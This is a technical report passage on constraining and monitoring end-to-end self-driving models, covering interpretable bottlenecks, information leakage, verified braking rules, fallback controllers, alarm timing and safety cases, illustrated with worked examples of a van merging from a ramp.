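A replacement test can show that a planner relies on the van's token, but the result may no longer hold after the next round of training. Engineers can remove some of this uncertainty by limiting the routes through which information reaches the planner. If a list of detected vehicles is the planner's only source of information about traffic, there is no hidden path through the BEV grid to test for. But the architecture can't guarantee that the planner uses the list, and the planner loses any traffic information the list leaves out.

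The table orders four common constraints from weakest to strongest.

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary training task | The features contain enough to predict the labels, with a measured error | The planner may ignore that information |
| Structured tokens | Information about the scene reaches the planner in one vector per element, if no other path exists | The vectors may contain anything else the model has learned to encode |
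| Strict bottleneck | The plan depends only on named, readable quantities | The exact values may carry extra information |
| Hard rule on the output | No plan that breaks the rule reaches the brakes or steering | The rule may act on a wrong position or speed |

### Auxiliary tasks and structured tokens

An auxiliary task makes the model predict something besides the plan, such as boxes around vehicles. The training program adds the errors together,

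*L* = *L*(plan) + λ₁*L*(boxes) + λ₂*L*(map) + … ,

where each λ sets how much a task counts. The main benefit is a richer training signal. A plan of six waypoints gives the program 12 numbers to correct in each frame, while 20 labelled vehicles with a position, size, heading and speed give it 120. Guan and colleagues call auxiliary tasks one of the main reasons that modern end-to-end models work.

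Engineers remove auxiliary *supervision* after training but keep auxiliary *interfaces* in the car. Supervision improves the model's features without slowing the car's computer. An interface helps with debugging and monitoring, but it adds delay and needs calibration. PARA-Drive, the parallel model from Weng and colleagues, can run with or without its auxiliary interfaces.

UniAD provided the best-known early evidence for auxiliary tasks. In *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran ablations that removed tasks, and concluded that perception and prediction help when engineers organise them around planning. This evidence was open-loop, however, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop. The later ablations by Weng and colleagues also showed that the tasks can be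 useful even when the links between the modules are not.

Another experiment shows how much UniAD depends on perception labels. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) compared two versions of UniAD, one trained from a network that had already learned BEV perception and the other from a network that had only learned to classify ordinary photographs. The second version had training losses about 20 points higher on average and a clearly larger L2 error. The paper's own model, UAD, uses a simpler perception task based on directions around the car instead of 3D boxes, and it planned about as well with no pre-training. So a model built around detailed perception tasks seems to need good perception training, but a planner does not necessarily need those tasks.

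Structured tokens restrict the planner only if it has no other input. According to the supplement to *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, UniAD's planner also receives the dense BEV features, so the van can still affect the plan even if it has no token. SparseDrive has no dense grid, so its planner lacks that extra input. But its tokens are still latent vectors, which can contain more information than their name suggests, as PARA-Drive's map tokens probably did.

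Closing the path also has a drawback. Guan and colleagues warn that sparse tokens may miss small obstacles, road texture and unusual objects. A mattress in the lane may not resemble anything the model has learned to represent with a token, and a planner without a BEV grid would have no other source of information about it.

### A strict bottleneck

A strict bottleneck passes only quantities with agreed meanings to the planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) adds such a bottleneck to an existing driving planner. The original planner generates several candidate trajectories, and a network gives each a reward based on latent features. The modified planner, CW-Net, converts those features into probabilities for named concepts, then calculates the reward from the probabilities alone.

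To illustrate the appeal with invented numbers, suppose the reward is twice the probability of "making progress" minus five times the probability of "too close to the vehicle ahead".

| Candidate | Making progress | Too close | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Brake for the van | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The car brakes. If the classifier had given "too close" a probability of 0.2 for holding speed, that candidate would have scored 0.8 and the car would have kept going. An engineer could then trace the failure to one wrong number, which is what the fourth step of STPA requires. The paper calls such an explanation causally faithful because the decision depends only on the concepts.

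That is correct for the choice between candidates, but the candidate generator comes before the bottleneck and uses the full scene description. If every candidate keeps the car at its current speed, no set of concept probabilities can make the car brake. An analyst would have to add the generator to the control structure as a separate source of failure.

Engineers can also test the two sides of a strict bottleneck separately. They can measure perception on labelled recordings and test the planner in a simulator that supplies vehicle positions without rendering images. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five did this with *perception error models*, which add realistic mistakes, such as a missed vehicle or a misplaced box, to the simulator's true positions. The method makes large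 test programmes much cheaper, but it works only if the values in the simulator contain the same information as those in the car.

### Leakage

A readable quantity can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which is called leakage. CW-Net is trained both to predict the concept labels and to match the original planner's driving decisions. If the correct label for "too close" is yes, then 0.91 and 0.97 are both good predictions. The model could output the higher value when the road is wet, and the reward layer could learn to brake earlier in response. An engineer would read both numbers as "too close" and not know that the difference between them encodes whether the road is wet.

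Coordinates leave even more room for extra information. If the team accepts a position error of up to half a metre in either direction, a coordinate can take any value within a one-metre range. In steps of one centimetre, that is 100 values, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. With the same tolerance, two position coordinates, a length and a width could together hold about 26 bits, while recording whether the van's indicator is flashing takes only one.

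These examples show that leakage is possible, but not that it happens in CW-Net or any other driving model. A team can test for it by rounding the values before they reach the planner. If the team rounds each position to the nearest half metre and the driving gets much worse than errors of that size should make it, the planner was probably using information hidden in the smaller digits. The team can also replace perception's values with the true ones from a simulator. A planner that depends on leaked information may then drive worse, even though its inputs are more accurate.

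Engineers can remove the incentive by training perception first, freezing it, and then training the planner, so that planning errors can't change what perception encodes. Some information may still leak by accident, for instance if bounding boxes jitter more in rain. The larger drawback is that freezing gives up joint training, which is the main reason for building an end-to-end model. A team therefore has to choose between perception outputs that suit the planner and outputs that the team can interpret literally.

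### What a narrow interface leaves out

Kapse's (2026) literature review, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label but omits the surrounding context. Suppose the omitted context includes the merging van's indicator, which starts flashing two seconds before the van changes lane. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a planner that receives the indicator signal can begin to brake with a gap of 50 metres, while one that receives only boxes has to wait until the van moves, when the gap is 30 metres. The PARA-Drive experiments measured a loss of this kind when the planner received decoded boxes instead of the tokens they were decoded from.

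A narrow interface also passes perception's mistakes on to the planner. If perception misses the van, a planner behind a strict bottleneck can't recover, while UniAD's planner may still brake using information from the BEV grid. The extra path that makes a causal scenario unreliable can therefore also prevent a crash. *UniTeD* (2026) reports better plans from training perception and planning together than from training them separately, and attributes the gain to a wider flow of information and less accumulation of errors. The comparison supports joint training but doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

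An interface can be too narrow even when its contents aren't readable. UniAD's planner gathers the information it uses into a single trajectory token. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested different planning heads, the parts of the network that produce the plan, on Dev10, a small closed-loop test set.

| Version of UniAD | Driving score |
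|---|---|
| Original head and waypoints | 45.12 |
| Original head, with a path and a speed category | 43.03 |
| Original head, with separate waypoints for path and timing | 56.44 |
| Original head, with speeds scored on several criteria | 40.50 |
| New head, with the same scoring and separate tokens for each criterion | 59.44 |

The last two versions have the same training objective, and the new head raises the score by 19 points. The paper's explanation is that a single token can't carry the different evidence each criterion needs. That is plausible, but the gain may also come from the new head having more capacity. Either way, the useful structure follows driving criteria rather than the usual division into perception, prediction and planning. The new tokens are also named, so an analyst would have to test whether each one does what its name suggests.

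### Does structure reduce the data needed?

The most ambitious argument for modules is that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than a system made of meaningful parts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who both worked at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, make this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016).

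Testing a driving system as one unit takes many examples when failures must be rare. Suppose the system is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of cases. If it actually fails twice that often, testers should expect one failure in every 1 / (2ε) examples. When ε is one in a billion, that is one failure in every 500 million examples. With far fewer examples, testers can't tell an acceptable system from one that fails twice as often as allowed.

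Now suppose that an accident requires several things to go wrong together. The camera detector misses a vehicle, the radar detector misses it too, and so on, for *T* events *z*₁, *z*₂, … *z*_T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an event *c*-approximately independent of the earlier ones if their occurrence multiplies its probability by no more than *c*. The chance that all of them happen is then

P(accident) ≤ *c*ᵀ · P(*z*₁) · P(*z*₂) · … · P(*z*_T).

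In their example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and *c* is 1.1. The bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

They also derive bounds from a finite test. If no event occurs in *m* examples, each probability is at most 4 ln(*T*/δ) / *m* with confidence 1 − δ. For a million examples, three events and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per event. Multiplying the three bounds and allowing for *c* gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Applying the same formula to the whole system as one unit gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so assuming near independence lowers the bound by a factor of about two billion.

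Almost all of that improvement comes from the value of *c*, which the test doesn't measure. To check that the radar still fails only 1.1 times in a million when the camera has failed, a team needs about a million camera failures. At one failure per million examples, that takes a trillion examples. If heavy spray causes the camera failures and also makes each of the other two events happen half the time, the chance of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly 200 billion times the bound.

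The formula also describes backups, where the car fails only if every part fails. Perception, prediction and planning form a chain when each depends on the one before, and a single failure anywhere can cause a crash. If each of the three fails once in a million cases, together they can cause up to three failures in a million. Naming the parts doesn't make them backups for one another, and modules that read the same BEV features are also unlikely to fail independently.

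Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than it misses vehicles in general. They argue that dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to see, and that rare types are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. The assumption is reasonable for a car in the same lane but less so for a merging van, which may be close and still half outside the camera's view.

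Their bound for the whole car adds up the failures of its parts and one more term,

P(failure) ≤ 2 Σ P(module *j* fails) + P(failure | all modules work).

They expect the last term to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. With a learned planner, the term could also include many ordinary failures in which every module passes its own test but together they produce a bad plan. For example, InterFuser's planner sometimes treated the road as clear when the agent's own detections showed a car dangerously close. A team can count such a case as a planner failure only if its definition of a working planner is strict enough to exclude it. Otherwise the team has to estimate the last term by testing the whole car, which requires all the examples that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

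Newer theory gives a more modest reason to label intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyzes models that reach an answer by applying the same learned step *T* times, as language models do when they write out their reasoning. It proves that the number of training examples needed doesn't grow with *T* if the examples include every intermediate step and the step comes from a family of functions of limited complexity. With only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to *T*, so ten steps could require up to ten times as much data, rather than exponentially more. The theory doesn't transfer directly to driving, because perception and planning are different functions.

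Labels can also make learning harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the intermediate step is arbitrarily hard to learn but the final answer is always 0, so a learner judged only on the answer needs no examples. A milder version occurs in traffic. If the car must stop for anything large in its lane, the planner doesn't need to distinguish a van from a horsebox, but a perception module with labels for both still has to learn the difference.

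### Splitting a network after training

Another option is to train first and look for module boundaries later. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), then at the car supplier Continental, proposed this in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. They were concerned that the effort needed to argue that a network is safe grows exponentially with its size, so several small networks should be easier to assess than one large one.

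The procedure has six steps:

1. Find out which human concepts the network has learned, and where.
2. Prune the network by deleting weak connections.
3. Identify the part that describes the scene and the part that interprets the description.
4. Split the network between them.
5. Evaluate the pieces and retrain them if necessary.
6. Assess each piece separately.

Engineers find a concept in the network by training a linear probe on a layer's output. Schwalbe and Schels also want to write formal rules using these concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" or "trajectories keep safe distance from obstacles". A solver would then search for inputs that break a rule, and engineers would retrain the network on those counterexamples.

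They tested only the search for concepts, on a small network that recognised 15 types of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. They searched for the digits on speed-limit signs and measured the overlap between each digit's predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The best result for the digit "3" was 0.47. This is some evidence that the network represents digits, but a digit on a cropped image of a sign is a much simpler concept than a van's intention to merge.

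The harder choice is what to pass to the second piece after the split. If it still receives the whole layer, it can use information the probes didn't identify, so the boundary constrains nothing. If it receives only the identified concepts, the split becomes a strict bottleneck that discards the rest of the layer. Retraining the second piece alone might recover some of the lost performance, but retraining both pieces together would again reward leaking extra information through the concepts.

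*Driving the Wrong Way* avoids this choice by leaving the model whole. It links the concepts it extracts to the scores the model gives each candidate trajectory. The model keeps its full capacity, but the method doesn't limit what the planner uses, and retraining may change the concepts.

### Rules proved for the output

A hard rule on the output doesn't depend on how information travels inside the model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove such a rule for a car on a single lane with one other car. They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, and check each step with a program called KeYmaera X.

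Their model of the road repeats a loop. The other car chooses any acceleration within its physical limits, the controlled car chooses its own, and both move according to the laws of motion until the next decision, at most *T* seconds later. The rule must hold for every choice that the other car could make. When the controlled car is behind, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The follower is safe if it could still stop in time, which requires

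gap > *v*² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*,

where *v* is its own speed, *b* is the braking it can always count on, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *B* is that car's hardest braking. The proof shows that if this condition holds at the start and every action obeys the rule, the condition still holds after each round. The cars therefore never collide, however long the trip.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s is following a van at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 90 metres to stop and the van needs 40, so the required gap is 50 metres. The rule permits actions other than braking only when there is room to delay braking. If the car decides ten times a second, it travels 3 metres between decisions at constant speed, so it needs a gap of more than 53 metres to hold its speed. To accelerate at 5 m/s², it needs about 56 metres.

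The van in the highway merge enters the lane 30 metres ahead. The proof doesn't cover this situation, because it applies only to a single lane and excludes starting positions from which no controller could guarantee safety. The rule would still command braking at once, which would prevent the crash if the van kept its speed.

Prebet and colleagues applied the rule in two ways to a neural network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. A monitor replaces any forbidden action with a fallback, while a shield picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. They ran 1,000 simulated drives in which the car ahead braked hard. The unprotected network crashed in 99.6% of them, and neither protected version crashed. The network had trained in traffic where the car ahead seldom braked hard, so it had learned little about the most dangerous case.

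They also tried to prove that the network was safe without protection. A verification program searched all the inputs the rule covers and found 14,917 regions where the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations from those regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking could have avoided. They then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking, and it completed 1,000 test drives without a crash. Those drives were evidently poor evidence of safety, because the program still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from them produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard.

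That second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and the search took 1.9 hours. Search time grows exponentially with network size, so nobody could search a model like UniAD this way. A rule on the output is much easier to apply to a large model, since it needs only the proposed action and the positions and speeds of the two cars.

The proof relies on perception for those positions and speeds. Suppose the true gap is 35 metres and the van is travelling at 20 m/s, so the rule should command braking. If perception overestimates the van's speed as 25 m/s, the gap required to hold speed drops to 30.5 metres and the rule lets the car continue. If perception misses the van, the rule has no gap to check.

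The proof also applies only if the car behaves as modelled. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" action lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to retrain the network with direct control of acceleration before the proof applied. An STPA analyst would classify this error as a command that the controlled process carries out wrongly.

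Five handled more complicated roads with an optimiser, a program that searches for the best trajectory within fixed limits. Hawasly and colleagues describe hard constraints on physical feasibility, road boundaries and collisions, and softer preferences for comfort and progress. The full search was too slow for fast traffic, so they trained a network to imitate it and used a lighter optimiser to correct the network's trajectory. They acknowledge that this version can't guarantee every constraint, because the optimiser may run out of time before it finds a solution. The car then needs another safe action.

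### Performance and the companies' positions

Closed-loop results don't consistently favour more structure or less. In 2024, UAD scored 41 points higher than VAD on a long-route benchmark in the CARLA simulator, although it has simpler perception tasks. In 2025, Tang and colleagues added structure by separating the scene from the car's own motion, and their model, AdaptiveAD, beat VAD by 49.5 to 44.4 on Bench2Drive. In the 2026 experiment with UniAD's planning, two of the four changes raised the driving score and the other two lowered it.

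Each of these comparisons changes more than structure. UAD and VAD differ in their labels, training and planning methods, and a new planning head changes the number of tokens as well as their roles. Guan and colleagues add that the controller that follows the trajectory can hide a planner's weaknesses, so even two scores from the same benchmark may not measure the same thing. Still, the results show that readable structure does not always make a car drive worse.

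Companies disagree about how much structure to keep. Mobileye argues for separate parts with clear meanings. The company Five sought a compromise, with learned components inside an architecture that has explicit safety limits, and Hawasly and colleagues describe interpretability as necessary but not sufficient for safe prediction. Waymo keeps structured outputs in a model that it can train end to end, while Tesla has moved toward a single network. All of these companies had products or development programmes built on the approach they defended, and none has published a test of the same model driving with and without the constraint.

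## What can the vehicle do when an internal monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car has a safer option than the model's plan and enough time to take it. The car could ask the driver to take over, choose a different plan, or switch to a separate driving program. Designers have described all of these responses but have rarely set deadlines for them. The warning times measured so far are too short for some of them.

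### From a takeover request to deactivation

UniSTPA's runtime design has three monitors. The EgoMotion Monitor checks the car's own motion, the Perception Monitor checks perception quality, and the Trajectory Monitor checks whether the planned path is reasonable. A Decision-Making Module picks one of four responses according to the type and severity of the risk. Kou and colleagues name the four responses but don't define them, so the right-hand column gives one plausible reading of them for the merging van.

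| Response | What the car would do about the van |
|---|---|
| Takeover request | Prompt the driver to brake |
| Performance degradation | Keep driving, but slower and with a longer gap |
| Functional escalation | Let an active-safety function, such as emergency braking, override the plan |
| System deactivation | Switch off automated driving |

The design has no thresholds or time limits. If the car worked through the levels in order, waiting for the driver before braking, it could reach the van while still on the first level. The module therefore has to account for the time left as well as the severity of the risk.

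Deactivation is also dangerous if nobody is ready to drive. In a Level 3 car the driver may be looking elsewhere, so deactivation could cause a failure to hand over safely, which is one of the hazards on UniSTPA's list. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a stricter standard for abandoning a trip. The car must stay in safe states up to some finite time *K* and then remain in a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Stopping in place may not qualify. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, otonom sürüşte Tesla ve Waymo'yu yenmek istiyor* mentions Waymo robotaxis that blocked junctions during a power cut.

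### Choosing another plan

HySAFE-AI's mitigated architecture checks plans before the car follows them. Its Policy Monitor estimates how much to trust the driving model, using uncertainty measures and tests for unfamiliar inputs. The Safety Evaluator rejects trajectories that break written rules or the laws of physics. Plan Arbitration then selects the highest-confidence trajectory from those that pass both checks.

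Suppose the model proposes holding speed with a confidence of 0.9 and braking with a confidence of 0.6. If the Safety Evaluator has the van's position, it rejects the plan to hold speed and the car brakes. If perception missed the van, both plans pass and the car holds its speed. The Policy Monitor helps only if the model is uncertain or the scene looks unfamiliar.

Pitale and colleagues did not test this architecture on a driving model, and they warn that the extra computation could delay the car's response. Arbitration also needs at least one acceptable plan to choose from. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes what a car might do when it has none. Its software searches for a recovery trajectory, verifies it, and keeps checking for new hazards while the car follows it. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes as a last resort, but this braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified trajectory.

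### A separate fallback controller

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) traces to the computer scientist Lui Sha. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, high-assurance controller can run it independently. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches an unsafe state.

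In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) built a version inspired by dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people combine fast intuition with slower reasoning. TransFuser++, an end-to-end network, handles routine driving. The fallback relies on model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the car's motion to search repeatedly for the best trajectory over the next few seconds.

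The decision module draws a map of risk around the car. Each road user adds a bell-shaped hill of risk, and road edges, forbidden lanes and junctions where the car must give way add more. The module finds the highest risk along the network's planned path and switches to the fallback if it exceeds 0.7. For a car directly ahead in the highest risk category, the hill has the height

4 exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

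where *d* is the distance from that car's centre and σ is about 7 metres for a car 4.5 metres long. The risk passes 0.7 when the planned path comes within about 13 metres of the centre.

Janssen and colleagues ran 160 simulated drives in which another vehicle ran a red light.

| Collisions | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with fallback | Newer network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
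| With trees, fences and other parts of the road layout | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 89% fewer collisions counts only those with the other vehicle. Counting both kinds, the total falls 75%, from 48 to 12. All seven new collisions happened at one junction, where the fallback steered away from the oncoming vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could make. A fallback is another controller, so an STPA analyst has to look for its unsafe control actions too. The newer network, TransFuser v6, had only 8 collisions without a fallback. Janssen and colleagues did not test it with one, so it is unknown whether the fallback would help a better driving model, or by how much.

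The simulation also made the fallback's task easier. It ran slower than real time, so the decision module and fallback had no time limit. The simulator also gave the decision module the true speeds and lanes of other vehicles. The fallback in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), which adds a Simplex switch to a vision-language-action model, likewise has access to the true positions of all road users. A fallback on a real vehicle would have to estimate these values and would sometimes get them wrong.

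A fallback that only stops the car can prevent a crash, but it can also end the trip. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a separate safety layer braked when the learned system missed an obstacle in the lane, and each of those runs ended once the car had stopped. In a different simulator, the safety layer passed its detections to the planner early enough for the car to replan, and the car completed the route in a significant fraction of runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks focus on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and proposes checking whether the car can still complete its mission.

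### Fallback stacks in production cars

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have put a fallback of this kind into a car for sale, the CLA. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end stack (a complete set of driving software) for the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. According to NVIDIA's product page, the second stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. In TechInformed's *CES 2026: Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. The evaluator's name and function closely match those in the architecture that Pitale and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, proposed.

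Separate software does not make the stacks fully independent. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) reports on a test ride in a CLA with cameras, radar and a single Orin processor. Both stacks apparently ran on that processor, so a fault in it could stop both. Dirt on a camera could also affect both. The CLA is a Level 2 car, so the supervising driver is a further safeguard.

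More independence requires more hardware. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) lists redundant computers and lidar as well as cameras and radar for a planned Level 4 S-Class, which would need no driver within its permitted area. There is little public evidence of how well these arrangements work. When the companies extended their partnership in October, the announcement contained no independent safety results, according to Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*. The makers' descriptions also omit how often the evaluator switches stacks and how long a switch takes.

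### How much time a warning leaves

Results for the Structured Representation Probe, which predicts failures from a driving model's tokens, can be used to estimate how much time the vehicle has to respond to an alarm. Liang and colleagues report a mean lead time that counts every missed failure as zero seconds, so dividing it by the share of failures caught gives the average warning time for those failures. The running time in the last column is calculated from the probe's running time and the share of the model's running time that this represents.

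| Driving model | Mean lead, misses counted as zero | Failures caught | Mean lead when caught | Model's running time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.701 s | 49.7% | 1.41 s | 0.24 s |
| UniAD | 1.124 s | 72.5% | 1.55 s | 0.95 s |
| VAD | 1.229 s | 71.3% | 1.72 s | 0.21 s |

Liang and colleagues measure these leads from the earliest alarm in the two seconds before a failure, even if that alarm then stops. A monitor that fired at random in 5% of frames would have a mean lead of about 1.3 seconds on the failures that its alarms happened to precede, so the leads are not evidence of how early the probe detects danger. They are still useful for working out what a car could do with such a warning.

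At 100 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in 1.41 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, would reduce its speed by about 40 km/h in that time. If the obstacle is stationary, braking also gives the car more time to slow down before reaching it. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 43 km/h instead of 100, making the crash much less severe.

The merging van is an easier case because it is moving in the same direction as the car. If the car is closing at 10 m/s, a warning 1.41 seconds before impact comes when the gap is 14.1 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² uses up 10² / (2 × 8), or about 6.3 metres, of that gap before the car matches the van's speed. The remaining 7.8 metres allow a delay of just under 0.8 seconds before braking starts. If the brakes take half a second to respond, about 0.3 seconds remain for everything else.

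An automatic system might barely manage that. DriveTransformer needs 0.24 seconds per step on a data-centre processor, and if the simulator waits for the model to finish, the measured lead doesn't include this time. UniAD needs nearly a second per step, so its warning would come too late to prevent this crash. Manufacturers would speed up both models before putting them in a car, but the calculation shows that the driving model's running time can matter more than the probe's.

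A takeover request can't work on this timescale. The driver would have 0.3 seconds to notice the prompt, look up, find the van and press the brake. Engineers would have to measure takeover times with drivers in the actual car, but even a quick takeover would use up most of the warning. If a takeover took three seconds, the prompt would have to come before the van left the ramp, because the crash happens three seconds after the merge. Takeover requests are better suited to problems the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of the stretch of highway where it is allowed to drive itself.

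Kou and colleagues identify other reasons why a takeover prompt may fail. The monitor may respond poorly to sudden changes, the message may reach the driver's display late, the threshold may be badly set, or the prompt may not be noticeable enough at high speed. Each of these would leave the driver even less time to take over.

### How many false alarms a car can tolerate

The lead times above come from the threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. At 20 frames a second, this rate produces an average of one false-alarm frame a second, or 3,600 an hour.

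These 3,600 frames produce fewer separate alarms, because false alarms come in runs. Consecutive camera images are similar, and the model's features also carry information from earlier frames. A lorry parked close to the lane might keep the score above the threshold until the car has passed it. If runs last two seconds on average, there are 90 false alarms an hour, falling to 18 if they last ten seconds.

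Either rate would be unacceptable if each alarm made the car brake hard. How many false alarms people would accept depends on how the car responds, and the limits in this table are only illustrative. The last column assumes runs of two seconds.

| Response | Unneeded responses allowed | Share of frames that may be false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer gap to the vehicle ahead | One an hour | 0.06% |
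| Takeover request | One in 10 hours | 0.006% |
| Hard braking | One in 300 hours, roughly a year of driving for many people | 0.0002% |

The limit for hard braking is about 27,000 times lower than 5%. Engineers can meet it by raising the threshold, but the probe will then miss more failures, and Liang and colleagues do not report how many it would catch at such a setting. Requiring half a second of continuous alarm would remove false alarms that last a single frame but few of the longer ones. It would also take longer than the 0.3 seconds available in the van example.

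As the driving model improves, false alarms become more common relative to real failures. According to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, NVIDIA discusses reliability levels of around one critical event in tens of millions of driving hours. If a model had one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and its monitor triggered one needless stop in 300 hours, there would be about 33,000 needless stops for every real failure. Some of those stops could cause rear-end crashes, and the STPA table for the merge lists hard braking with a vehicle close behind as an unsafe control action.

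An unreliable alarm can first trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. The car could ease off the accelerator and build up brake pressure when the probe fires, then brake hard only if a second monitor confirms the danger. This works only if the second monitor can detect what the first one missed or misjudged.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor that reads the driving model's own features needs little extra computation because the model has already computed them. But if perception never forms a token for the van, the actor tokens contain no sign of it, and the ego tokens may represent a car driving safely on an open road. A probe could easily give that scene a low risk score. Janssen and colleagues' decision module has the same weakness. It takes the positions of other vehicles from the network's own boxes, so a missed vehicle adds no risk to the map.

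Aniculaesei and colleagues monitor a delivery vehicle using evidence separate from the driving model. One check searches lidar data for anything inside a zone based on the vehicle's braking path, and another rejects camera images that are too blurred. Either problem can trigger an emergency stop, and only a safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can release the brake. The lidar check doesn't need to identify an object to detect it, so it could detect a van that the driving model had missed.

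On a highway, the same rule would treat some normal following distances as dangerous, as InterFuser's control contract did. A highway version would have to account for other vehicles' speeds, like the braking rule that Prebet and colleagues proved.

The table compares three kinds of monitor in the ramp merge.

| Situation | Probe on the model's features | Rule applied to the model's own boxes | Separate radar or lidar check |
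|---|---|---|---|
| Perception forms no token for the van | Probably misses it | Misses it | Detects the van once it is in the lane |
| Perception is right, but the planner holds speed | May detect it if similar failures were in its training data | Detects it | Detects it |
| The forecast keeps the van on the ramp | May detect it | Detects it only after the van has moved over | Detects it only after the van has moved over |
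| Spray hides the van from the cameras | May react to the unusual features | Misses it | Radar probably detects the van; lidar may not |
| The van stays on a ramp that curves alongside the lane | May raise a false alarm | Usually correct if the box is accurate | May place the van in the lane and brake needlessly |

Of the three, only the probe might give a warning before the van changes lane, because the other two respond only once a conflict is visible. It is also the hardest to rely on, since nobody can say in advance which merges it will detect. A separate sensor has more predictable limits, but it adds hardware, and its output can contradict the driving model's when the model is right.

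The car then needs a rule for when the probe and the radar check disagree. Suppose the probe catches 50% of failures, the radar check catches 80%, and their misses are independent. If either can trigger hard braking, the car responds to 90% of failures but also to every false alarm from both. If both must agree, the car responds to far fewer false alarms, but it also responds to only 40% of failures and never brakes for a van that the probe has missed.

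## What do safety cases and approval rules require from inside the model?

A manufacturer that has built monitors and a fallback still has to convince regulators that the car is safe enough to sell. It usually does so with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case contains *claims* about the system, *evidence* in the form of test results, analyses and records, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

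A safety case can include evidence from inside a driving model, but no major standard or approval rule appears to require any particular kind.

### A branch for the merging van

A full safety case for a car has many branches. This one covers the highway merge, with invented test numbers.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In ramp merges, the gap stays above the minimum [H] | Claims 2 to 5 together |
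| 2 | The model forms a token for the merging vehicle and places it in the car's lane | 3,000 labelled merges without a miss |
| 3 | When the token is correct, the model brakes in time | Simulated merges and token-replacement tests |
| 4 | When the token is missing, a radar check raises an alarm (**weakest step**) | 300 merges in which the team deleted the token |
| 5 | After an alarm, the fallback brakes in time | Track tests |

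Claim 2 is the internal constraint, and claim 4 covers its monitor. Claim 3 needs evidence from both the replacement tests and the simulated merges. If the planner brakes for some other reason, the 3,000 labelled merges are weak evidence of whether the car will brake.

If a test has *n* independent trials and no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With no misses in 3,000 merges, the team can therefore claim a miss rate below about 0.1%. To show that the radar check overlooks at most 1% of the model's misses, the team needs about 300 real misses, all caught by the radar check. At one miss per 1,000 merges, collecting them would take about 300,000 merges.

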